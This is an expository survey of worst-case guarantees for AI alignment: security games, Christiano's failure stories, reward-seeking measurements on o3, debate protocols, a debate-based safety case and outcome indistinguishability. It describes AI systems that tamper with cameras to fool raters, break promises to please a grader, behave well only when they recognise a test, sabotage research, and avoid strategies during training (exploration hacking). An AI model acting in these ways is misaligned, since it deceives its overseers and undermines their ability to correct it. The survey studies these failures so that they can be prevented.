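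The theorem is useful because it lets engineers work on harmlessness and helpfulness separately, but it does not make either easier to achieve. Engineers still have to build a boring module that recognises harm, and Villa and colleagues expect it to need about as much computation as the creative module.

Another of their theorems shows that a security requirement can be so strict that it rules out useful systems. An adversary assembles n − 1 labelled pictures of cats and dogs and two versions of one more, and must tell from the trained model which version the training data included. Let ε be the best advantage any adversary can achieve. A hybrid argument then reverses the labels one at a time. Each reversal changes the probability of any particular answer by at most 2ε, and after n reversals the model has learned to call every cat a dog. If the learning method works equally well whatever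 the animals are called, its accuracy is at most

1/2 + nε.

If ε is negligible, the model does hardly better than a coin toss. Villa and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidentiality fundamentally conflicts with usefulness. They are right for negligible ε, but the formula is much less restrictive for concrete values. With 10,000 pictures, an accuracy of 99 per cent requires only an ε of at least 0.49/10,000, or about 0.00005. The theorem therefore does not rule out an accurate model that reveals almost nothing about any single picture. Alignment definitions that demand a negligible chance of failure could face similar impossibility results, even where a small and useful concrete bound is achievable.

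### Reasons to plan for the worst strategy

Even with a satisfactory test for harm, it would be unclear whether the guarantee should cover every model M. Many alignment researchers recommend a "security mindset", the habit of assuming that any flaw in a design will eventually matter. Their reasons differ and depend on different facts.

A capable system whose aims conflict with those of its developers would look for actions that get past the checks. Even if dangerous actions are a tiny fraction of all possible actions, that doesn't make the system safe, because it is searching for them. Closing nine of ten loopholes achieves little if the system can find the tenth.

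Another reason to assume the worst is that it makes the problem simpler. The inventors of public-key encryption assumed an eavesdropper who reads every message, though they did not think this was the usual situation. A method that works under that assumption also works in every milder situation, so nobody has to estimate how often people are listening.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) relies mainly on this second reason. Christiano calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. Christiano aims to find a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how it produces such a system, whatever neural networks turn out to be like, and works by alternating between proposing a method and inventing a story in which it fails.

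For example, a system might learn to predict what its cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and the system searches for plans whose videos would get high ratings. In Christiano's failure story, the system understands the world better than the people do. It finds a plan to quietly acquire resources and use them to tamper with the cameras, so that the video shows a better future than any plan could actually achieve. The raters approve the plan because they can't see anything wrong in the video.

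One fix is for AI assistants to point out consequences that the raters have missed. This may not work in Christiano's next story, which concerns events off camera, such as what code is running on some computer. The system predicts these events using a model of the world that training found through a vast search. If nobody can divide that search into pieces that assistants could check, the raters cannot obtain the predictions they need.

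Some stories are impossible. Christiano noticed this about one in which the system simulated the world atom by atom, since the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the difficulty that story illustrated also arose in a version where the system merely used concepts unfamiliar to people.

Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives this process at 25 to 50 per cent. Even then, he did not expect a literal proof of safety, but at best convincing arguments and some years of failing to find a plausible failure story. This resembles the standard by which people trusted ciphers before 1982. Christiano drew a more hopeful comparison with the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers also told stories about how someone might learn a secret, and these gradually developed into definitions such as semantic security. But he admitted that people may disagree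 about whether a story about the world is plausible, because nobody can describe it completely, whereas a computer scientist's worst case is usually a mathematical object with a complete description, such as a network on which an algorithm runs slowly.

### Objections to worst-case guarantees

In the camera story, a system searches for plans that a grader will rate highly. If the grader's ratings contain random errors, a wider search finds plans with larger errors in their favor. With a million equally good plans and normally distributed errors, the winning plan is overrated by almost five standard deviations on average. If some plans can fool the grader completely, a thorough search will find them.

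Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, responds that developers should not build systems of this kind, and calls grading that withstands such a search "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Suppose a developer wants diamonds and trains a system to care only about how many diamonds a very clever person would expect from each plan. That system has a reason to look for plans that the person would overrate. A system that cared about diamonds themselves would have no such reason, since fooling its own judgement would leave it with fewer of them. Its idea of a diamond could be somewhat imperfect without disaster, because nothing would be searching for the imperfections.

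Other critics object to treating training as an attack. People who break into computers study the defences, so a defence that stops 99 per cent of today's attacks may soon stop almost none. An alignment method that produces a well-behaved system 99 times in 100 should do about as well next time, because training is not an attempt to defeat the method. A badly misaligned system could become an adversary once it exists, but the possibility of such a system does not make the process that might produce it adversarial. These critics add that decent people would also behave badly under some extreme inputs, such as torture, and sensibly try to avoid them.

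Readers of *My research methodology* had a similar argument about bridges. One pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet newly built bridges almost always stand. Another replied that this is because engineers know how to design bridges that stand, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI.

Both objections suggest a weaker guarantee than the one for every M. It would include the random choices made in training:

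Pr[training produces an M that the overseer accepts and that then does something unacceptable] ≤ ε.

This definition allows dangerous models to exist if training hardly ever produces them. How much weaker that makes it depends on whether bad models adapt to the overseer's tests. Suppose half of all training runs produce a bad model, and the tests pass every good model and catch 90 per cent of the bad ones. A developer who retrains until a model passes ends up with a bad one in 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent, of cases. But if every bad model behaves well whenever it is tested, the tests catch none of them and the figure is 50 per cent.

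Turner's argument has a gap in the same place. Developers train systems by grading their behaviour, and as long as the grader is right, a system that cares about diamonds earns the same grades as one that cares about the grader's opinion. Whether training produces the first kind of system or the second is an empirical question.

### What training selects

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In the paper, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a scoring program in training, an evaluation, or a monitor in deployment.

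A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike when the grader rewards the right things, so the experiment needed a situation in which they would act differently. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

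A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding evaluations where the disagreement was about trivial style choices, such as double quotation marks. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the models' tendency to follow one of them changed comparatively little.

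Models sometimes recognise a test, which is a problem for any security game. Training the beliefs into the model, rather than stating them in the prompt, avoided this problem. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues chose as illustrations, one model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. A direct test of whom a model will obey may therefore measure its guess about what the evaluator wants.

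*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to give one reason why reward-seeking might grow. It compares reasoning about reward with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. A trick that suits one kind of task earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader will reward can help on every task. More varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking. In the model, this holds even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, provided that the training is varied enough. The variety required follows a power law in the initial probability of such reasoning, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor. The model is deliberately simple, and the post presents its claim about real training as a hypothesis. The o3 results fit the hypothesis, but they come from a single training run and do not separate the effect of variety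 from that of the amount of training.

The o3 experiment weakens the claim that a method which works 99 times in 100 will keep working at that rate. That claim holds only if the tests are independent of the strategies that training selects. A reward-seeking model does well on an alignment test because it expects the test to reward good behaviour, so its score is weak evidence of what it will do when it expects the grader to reward something else, or when no grader is present. Training against the bad behaviour may not help. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeking model that predicts its grader correctly receives the same high reward as a well-intentioned one, and training cannot penalise a difference that never shows in behaviour.

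The results also partly support Turner. They confirm that caring about a grader's opinion differs from caring about the intended result, and that the difference can matter. But they count against any hope that ordinary reinforcement learning will reliably produce a system that cares about the intended result. This evidence is limited too, because the models tested lacked the safety training that developers normally give before release, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks.

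These results do not show that the models were hostile. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty, which would be odd for a system trying to harm its developers. It could in principle be seeking reward only to protect some other goal, and the experiment gives no way to distinguish that from seeking reward for its own sake. The simpler reading is that training produced a general strategy for earning reward, and that the developers could not have told from the reward alone which strategy it was.

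That uncertainty is enough to justify a guarantee that covers many strategies. Cryptographers also consider "every PPT adversary" because they don't know which attack will come. Whether M is hostile would matter for other choices in the game, especially how much M may know about the tests and whether it may wait for a rare opportunity. The o3 results suggest letting M know about the tests even if we don't assume it is hostile, because a model that reasons about its grader can adapt to tests without wishing anyone harm.

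Training produces only some of the programs that run within t steps, so the guarantee need not cover them all. Critics of worst-case thinking are probably right that the programs training produces are a small and fairly uniform subset. A theorem could cover only the models that a stated training procedure can find with a stated amount of computation. Proving anything useful about that class would require a mathematical description of what training can find. So far, researchers have only simple models of training, such as the one in *Physics of RL*, and measurements on a few training runs.

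## Debate and interactive proofs: weak judges checking stronger systems

Interactive proofs avoid the question of which models training can find, because their guarantees cover every strategy of the party under examination. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier is a PPT algorithm that can ask questions and toss coins, and the system must meet two conditions:

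- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover convinces the verifier except with a small probability s, even a prover with unlimited computing power.

The zero-knowledge proof about squares is sound in this sense, because no amount of computation can find an answer to a challenge that has none. Cryptographers call a system an argument rather than a proof if it is sound only against polynomial-time provers.

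The verifier can be far weaker than the prover. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

### Twenty rounds of halving

A simpler method uses two provers who disagree. Suppose A and B each run a deterministic program for 2^20 (about a million) steps and report different outputs. The judge can carry out a single step but not a million. Everyone agrees on the starting state, the initial contents of the program's memory.

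1. The judge asks A for the state halfway through, after step 524,288.
2. B says whether that state is correct. If B accepts it, the dispute is about the second half. If B rejects it, the dispute is about the first half.
3. The judge repeats this with the disputed half.

After 20 rounds only one step is in dispute. A and B agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it, so the judge carries out that step and sees who is right.

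An honest A wins because every state it reports is true. An honest B accepts a state only if it is true, so against a dishonest A, the disputed stretch always starts with a true state and ends with a false one. When the stretch has shrunk to one step, that step is wrong and the judge sees the error. This holds no matter how much computing power the dishonest side has, and the honest side only has to run the program. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round.

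With only one prover, the judge could ask for all the states and check a random step, but this would find a single error with probability only 2^-20. Shamir's theorem avoids the problem by rewriting the computation as equations between polynomials, in which a single error spreads so widely that a few random checks reveal it. But this requires the complete program, and nobody can write a step as equations if it consists of asking a person whether, say, a contract clause is ambiguous. Theorists treat the person as an oracle, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that use an oracle. Halving still works, because the last disputed step can be a single question to a person.

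### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

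Irving and colleagues support debate with an analogy that treats the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. A judge who reads one agent's answer and evidence can settle only questions in NP, but a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE. The same reasoning applies to a board game. To verify that a move wins without watching a game, a judge would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. If both players are perfect, the judge can watch a single game instead, because each player always makes the move that is worst for the other.

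In their first experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the agents competed to convince it. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

The PSPACE result puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. The honest debater may need exponential time to find the right reply, which real AI systems do not have.

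### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could find the error. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example uses factoring. Let N be the product of two secret 1024-bit primes. Standard tests quickly show that N is not prime, without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to defend the claim that N is prime splits the numbers up to 2^1024 into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but not which one, and guessing in every round of halving would reach the factor with probability about 2^-1024. The dishonest debater is hard to catch because factoring is hard. An honest debater who always chose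 correctly would find the factor after about 1,024 rounds, so an efficient way to win this debate would also be an efficient way to factor N.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would cause trouble in practice, because the dishonest argument looks so different from an honest one. The dishonest physics arguments did not differ so obviously from honest ones. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, then argues from it as if it were certain. After many such steps, some of the sub-claims are almost certainly false, but nobody knows which.

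The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. One honest argument had around 30 claims and was less than half worked out. A dishonest opponent can always say that such an argument contains a flaw somewhere, and the two sides may hardly differ on any single claim. In this case, their largest disagreement over a final claim was whether its probability was nearly 100 per cent or 96 per cent. A judge can easily overlook that difference, but if 30 independent claims are each 96 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 29 per cent. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only where a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it is wrong only if it has many flaws. In the complexity analogy, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces PSPACE to MA, a much smaller class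 that consists roughly of problems whose solutions have a proof short enough to write out and check. This evidence comes from one team's debates about a few problems, but the factoring example shows that the difficulty is real in principle.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded by limiting the honest debater to polynomial time and leaving the dishonest one unlimited, whereas ordinary cryptography limits the attacker.

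A simple debate protocol checks a computation of T steps in three moves. Debater A writes out the complete record of the computation, debater B gives the location of a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that location. For 2^20 steps, B's message is a 20-bit number. The honest side always wins. The honest debaters need time O(T log T), where O hides constant factors. The judge needs time O(ℓ log T), where ℓ is the length of a question to a person, and the number of such questions does not depend on T.

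The protocol prevents obfuscation because A has to write down every step in a form a person could check. In the factoring example, the dishonest debater would have to write out a search through about 2^1024 numbers, which is impossible.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second protocol treats each human answer as random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI system reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system excludes one study as flawed and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the opponent disputes the estimate, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with it.

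Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long computation, so the theorem assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that shifting the probabilities of all human answers by at most δ shifts the probability of the final output by at most Kδ. The judge then needs O(K²) human answers, and the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result can raise this probability. Every computation of T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K of order T, but the method saves human effort only if K is much smaller than √T, which is 1,024 for 2^20 steps.

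As elsewhere in cryptography, a constant can be large, so collecting "a constant number of human judgements" may still be impractical. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, human answers to one disputed question. The proof is not optimised to keep this number small, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different constants.

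The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human answers accurately and that those answers are right, or at least right on average. If most people are wrong about a question, the debate will confirm their mistake. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) objects to this assumption and to the requirement that a person could check the full written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that requirement matters even when the argument has polynomial length. If an AI system reaches a conclusion in 10,000 steps and the version for people needs the square of that number, the system has to write out 100 million steps.

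### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore only a small part of the argument. One debater, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim at issue is true.
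2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims that are meant to settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round repeats steps 2 to 4 with it.
5. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim.

Each round compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new probabilities for the subclaims. The prover gains the difference if it correctly predicted the direction of the error, and loses it otherwise. In the last round, the human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover that exposes the estimator's error only in a late round still recovers its earlier losses.

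Suppose a dishonest prover splits the possible factors of N into ten ranges. The estimator doesn't know which range contains the factor, so it gives each "no factor here" claim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks a range at random and bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. Its average gain is zero, so the obfuscated argument fails even though the estimator hasn't found the false claim.

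The main theorem uses a measure of how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ. For example, suppose a claim rests on three true subclaims and holds if any two of them do. The expected number of wrong answers is at most 3δ, so the probability that at least two are wrong is at most 1.5δ, and ρ = 1.5. If the claim needs all three, ρ = 3.

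An honest prover who can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, against any estimator whatever. In the other direction, for every prover there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

Pr[the prover's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

For a question of length n, this estimator needs on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² steps, each of which may consult the prover's strategy. The upper limit on the payoff holds whether or not the argument is stable. Unstable arguments earn the prover little even if they are correct, so they make the method less useful but don't cause it to accept false answers.

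With three subclaims at each of ten levels, the full argument has 3^10 = 59,049 final questions. If any two of the three subclaims are enough at each level, the honest prover's payoff is at least 1/1.5^11, or about 1/87. If all three are necessary, the guaranteed payoff falls to 1/3^11, or about 1/177,000. The halving example is also unstable, because a stretch of computation is correct only if both halves are correct. With ρ = 2 and 20 levels, the guaranteed payoff is 2^-21, so the protocol does no better than checking random steps.

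The bound on the estimator's computation is large. Distinguishing good provers from bad ones requires an η well below 1/87. If η is a tenth of that, the bound in the two-out-of-three example exceeds 10^11 steps before multiplying by n and the hidden constant. The protocol saves human judgements, since each debate needs only one, but at this size the theorem does not guarantee a saving in computation. A trained estimator might need far fewer steps than the bound allows.

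The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to find it efficiently. It builds one by repeatedly correcting errors that the prover could detect, and each correction requires the true answers, which take exponential computation to obtain. Concrete security had a similar problem with attacks that exist but that nobody can find. Here it may be the defender's estimator that nobody can find, and whether training finds a good one is an empirical question.

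Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium where it commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. This is an average over questions, so it does not guarantee any particular answer. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. Three researchers who found and repaired it joined as authors. The error had stood for about a year, and the gap in OAEP's published security argument also lasted for some time.

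### Proofs without a second debater

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a single model to prove each of its answers to a fixed verifier that people have written and analysed. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 can answer 6 and supply the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none is larger than 6. The verifier therefore rejects every wrong answer, however capable or dishonest the model is.

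A model is β-self-proving if, on questions drawn from some distribution, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier that the answer is correct with probability at least β. Its answers are then correct with probability at least β − s, where s is the verifier's soundness error. With β = 0.9 and s = 0.01, the model is correct with probability at least 89 per cent.

A benchmark score could support a similar average, but the verifier also rejects every wrong answer to every question with probability at least 1 − s. If users start asking unusual questions, or the model behaves differently after deployment, β may fall and more answers may fail the check, but s does not change. We can therefore rely on this bound without knowing what training selected. Amit and colleagues train models either by having them imitate records of successful proofs or by rewarding them when the verifier accepts. The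 second method is closely related to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now use widely.

The verifier needs a definition of correctness, and nobody has one for harmless behaviour. Aaronson makes this point about interactive proofs in general in *Theory and AI Alignment*, where he suggests that the missing definition is "90% of the problem".

Debate uses a person's judgment in place of the definition. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They ask when a single prover can convince a judge about a computation that consults people. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that this is impossible in general, because a computation can depend on every answer from its oracle (here, the people consulted), and the judge would then have to check them all.

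Chen and colleagues get around this for robust computations, whose output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. Roughly, the prover lists all the questions and answers, and the judge puts a random sample of the questions to people. To change the output, the prover must falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers. If ε is 1 per cent, 500 random checks miss all the false answers with probability at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. Most of the proof is about ensuring that the prover has listed the right questions, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. A separate protocol needs only one oracle query if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, an assumption that may suit a database better than a person.

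| Result | Computing limits | Judge's cost | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | None on either debater | Polynomial time | Correct answer to any PSPACE question | Both debaters play perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed human answers | Honest side O(T log T), dishonest side unlimited | O(ℓ log T) time, O(1) human answers | Honest side always wins | Full written argument, correct human answers |
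| Doubly-efficient debate, random human answers | Honest side O(K²T log T), dishonest side unlimited | O(K² + ℓ log T) time, O(K²) human answers | Honest side wins with probability at least 3/5 | As above, with answers right on average and K small |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimator limited relative to the prover | One human judgement per debate | Payoff bounds how often the prover is right | Stable argument, reliable human answers, training reaches equilibrium |
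| Amit and colleagues | None on a dishonest model | Polynomial time | Rejects each wrong answer with probability at least 1 − s | Exact definition of a correct answer |
| Chen and colleagues, robust case | Honest prover polynomial, dishonest prover unlimited or polynomial | Human answers of order 1/ε | Rejects false claims with high probability | Output survives a fraction ε of changed answers |

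Stability, robustness and a small K all require that no small set of human answers can decide the outcome. Questions such as whether most studies support a drug can meet this requirement. Checking that every passage of a long legal contract is correct, an example that both the 2023 debate paper and Chen and colleagues use to motivate their work, fails it because one bad passage makes the contract bad. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority, but this helps little. With 1,000 passages and five readers for each, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still reverse the verdict, so the judge would have to check thousands of answers.

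### A safety case based on debate

A developer would need more than these theorems to argue that a real system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the rest of the argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The argument has four main claims:

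1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible, so neither debater could do much better with another strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below some ε during deployment, because debate and training continue.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Only two parts of this require mathematical proofs. The first is that efficient strategies of the required quality exist, and the second is that debate between them gives nearly the same answers as a hypothetical process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. Prover-estimator debate is meant to provide both proofs, and the July 2026 correction concerned this part of the argument.

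The remaining steps depend on evidence about training, people and the workplace. Buhl and colleagues would show that training has settled by observing that further training brings little improvement. But it might have settled on a poor strategy because the agent avoided trying strategies it did not want training to reinforce. They call this exploration hacking, and do not know how to rule it out reliably. They believe it is the main danger at this stage, but describe that belief as mostly a hunch. They leave the box for evidence blank, along with the box for stability. Trial debates would have to show that human judges make few systematic errors, and other tests would have to show that the AI model imitating those judges does so faithfully.

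To illustrate the fourth claim, suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions in a run and ε is 0.1 per cent. It may then make 100 bad decisions. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chooses these errors to do as much combined harm as possible, so the developer must show that 100 coordinated errors would not be enough to cause serious damage. The sketch does not cover settings where a single bad decision could be disastrous.

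Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety case on this basis yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for mostly justifying a finished system, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which aims to identify missing research before anyone builds the system, than to any company that writes its safety case just before release.

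### Experiments with judges

Experiments have begun to test the claims about judges, with mixed results. According to Buhl and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but this improvement had not carried over to cases where the debaters had little or no extra information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the rewards a weak judge assigns after a debate with those it assigns after seeing only an answer or hearing one adviser, and finds that debate helps. It also cites earlier work that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in skill, but success in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

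*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. With GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 as advisers, the collaborative format helped the weakest judge by 6.3 per cent on average, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent with stronger judges. If this holds more widely, debate is least suitable for the weakest judges, which need the most help. This result comes from only one pair of advisers, because the judges differed too little in ability with the other pair.

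People may be better judges than weak AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference, though the AI judges got their initial beliefs from a prompt, and some were not much weaker than the debaters. A safety case that relies on a model imitating human judges would have to show that the model's judgments change when people's would.

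Training puts more pressure on the judge than a single debate does, because it rewards any statement that wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker AI judge supervised a stronger model on mathematics. Debate kept the judge's performance stable, but the model's accuracy levelled off below what training on checked answers can achieve, and the researchers could not explain why. They expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes unless the rules restrict them. Equilibrium theorems do not rule out such exploitation, since they assume the final judgement is reliable.

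Classical soundness assumes that the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses that assumption by studying human verifiers who make mistakes while checking an answer. A person who has misunderstood a question, for example, may make the same mistake in every round.

### Comparison with hardness assumptions

Anyone can refute the assumption that factoring is hard by factoring a published number. Some claims in the debate safety case come fairly close to this standard. To refute the claim that training has reached an equilibrium, a critic can present a better strategy for one debater and measure its payoff by running debates. Buhl and colleagues suggest a test of this kind, in which the developer freezes the prover, trains the estimator further, and checks whether the prover's payoff falls.

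A failed attempt at refutation is weaker evidence here than in cryptography. Cryptanalysts want to factor the number, and the number can't affect how hard they try. But the debate test relies on further training a model that may be avoiding the better strategies.

The claim about human judges is harder to test. In mathematics, researchers can check judges' decisions against known answers, but debate is meant for questions where nobody has the answers, and people may make different mistakes there. Nobody has a procedure for calculating the stability of an argument in ordinary language, as one can for a formal argument. These assumptions also apply more narrowly than a hardness assumption. Hundreds of protocols rely on the same assumption about AES, whereas a claim that one training run reached equilibrium has to be established again for the next model.

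The prover's average payoff would be the easiest quantity for a developer to measure, and the prover-estimator theorem gives the value that indicates success. That value is about 1/87 in the example with ten levels and three subclaims. If the payoffs of single debates typically vary by about 1, a developer would need on the order of 100,000 debates to distinguish an average of 1/87 from half that value. Each debate ends in a judgement by a human or by a model imitating a human.

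## Guarantees for learned systems that cover every bounded test or every cost function

The debate theorems assume a reliable judge and a training process that reaches equilibrium. Some theorems about learned systems need neither assumption. They concern probability forecasts, hidden marks in AI-written text, and a cautious way of choosing actions, and each holds for every test or cost function in a large class.

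### Forecasts that pass every test in a class

Suppose a hospital uses a program that gives each patient a probability of surviving for five years. Each patient either survives or does not, so nobody can observe whether 70 per cent was right for a particular patient. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask instead whether a test could distinguish real outcomes from ones simulated using the forecasts.

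Pick a random patient i. The real outcome is what happened to that patient. The simulated outcome is the result of a coin toss that comes up "survived" with probability p(i), the program's forecast. A test T receives the patient's record and one of these outcomes, and outputs 0 or 1. The program satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of tests, up to an error ε, if for every T in the class,

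|Pr[T(i, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[T(i, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The formula resembles the definition of a pseudorandom generator, with nature in place of true randomness. The class of tests can be, for example, all circuits up to a certain size. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

- With no access, the test sees only the record and the outcome.
- With sample access, it also sees the forecast for that patient.
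- With oracle access, it can ask the program for forecasts about any other patients, real or invented.
- With code access, it can read the program itself.

For example, suppose the patients fall into two groups of equal size, and 80 per cent survive in group 1 but only 20 per cent in group 2. A program that forecasts 0.5 for everyone is right on average. Let T output 1 if the patient belongs to group 1 and survived. T outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on real outcomes and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.15.

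The training algorithm uses each successful test to correct the forecasts. Let Δ be the test's advantage (negative if the test outputs 1 more often on simulated outcomes), and let δ(i) = T(i, 1) − T(i, 0), the difference that survival makes to the test's output for patient i. The algorithm changes every forecast from p(i) to

p(i) + (Δ/2)·δ(i),

and cuts the result off at 0 or 1 if necessary. In the example, δ is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 2, so the forecast for group 1 rises by 0.075 to 0.575. T still succeeds, with an advantage of 0.1125, so the algorithm repeats the step. Each repair removes a quarter of the remaining gap. If ε is 0.01, ten repairs bring the forecast for group 1 to about 0.783, and ten more, using the matching test for group 2, bring that group's forecast down to about 0.217. Neither test then has an advantage above 0.01.

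The algorithm stops after a limited number of repairs even if the class of tests is enormous. If p*(i) is the true probability for patient i, the advantage Δ equals the average of (p*(i) − p(i))·δ(i). A test can therefore succeed only where the forecasts are wrong, and each repair moves them, on average, towards the truth. Each repair lowers the mean squared error by at least 3Δ²/4, which is more than 3ε²/4. The error starts at no more than 1/4, because the first forecast is 1/2 for everyone. The algorithm therefore makes at most 1/(3ε²) repairs, or 3,333 for ε = 0.01, however complicated the process that produces the outcomes. This bound does not include the work of finding a successful test and estimating its advantage from data. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) studies how much data the task requires.

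### Multicalibration and the price of stronger tests

The two lower levels of access correspond closely to definitions from research on fair algorithms. Passing tests with no access is nearly the same as multi-accuracy, which requires the average forecast to be right in each of many groups, which may overlap. Passing tests with sample access is nearly the same as multicalibration, which requires that among the people in each group who receive a forecast of v, about a fraction v have the predicted outcome.

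Suppose the program forecasts 1.0 for half of group 1 and 0.6 for the other half, depending on whether the patient's file number is odd. The average is still 0.8, so a test given only the group and the outcome cannot distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. A test that is also given the forecast can output 1 whenever a patient in group 1 had a forecast of 1.0 and died. It would output 1 for 5 per cent of all patients when the outcomes are real, and for none when they are simulated.

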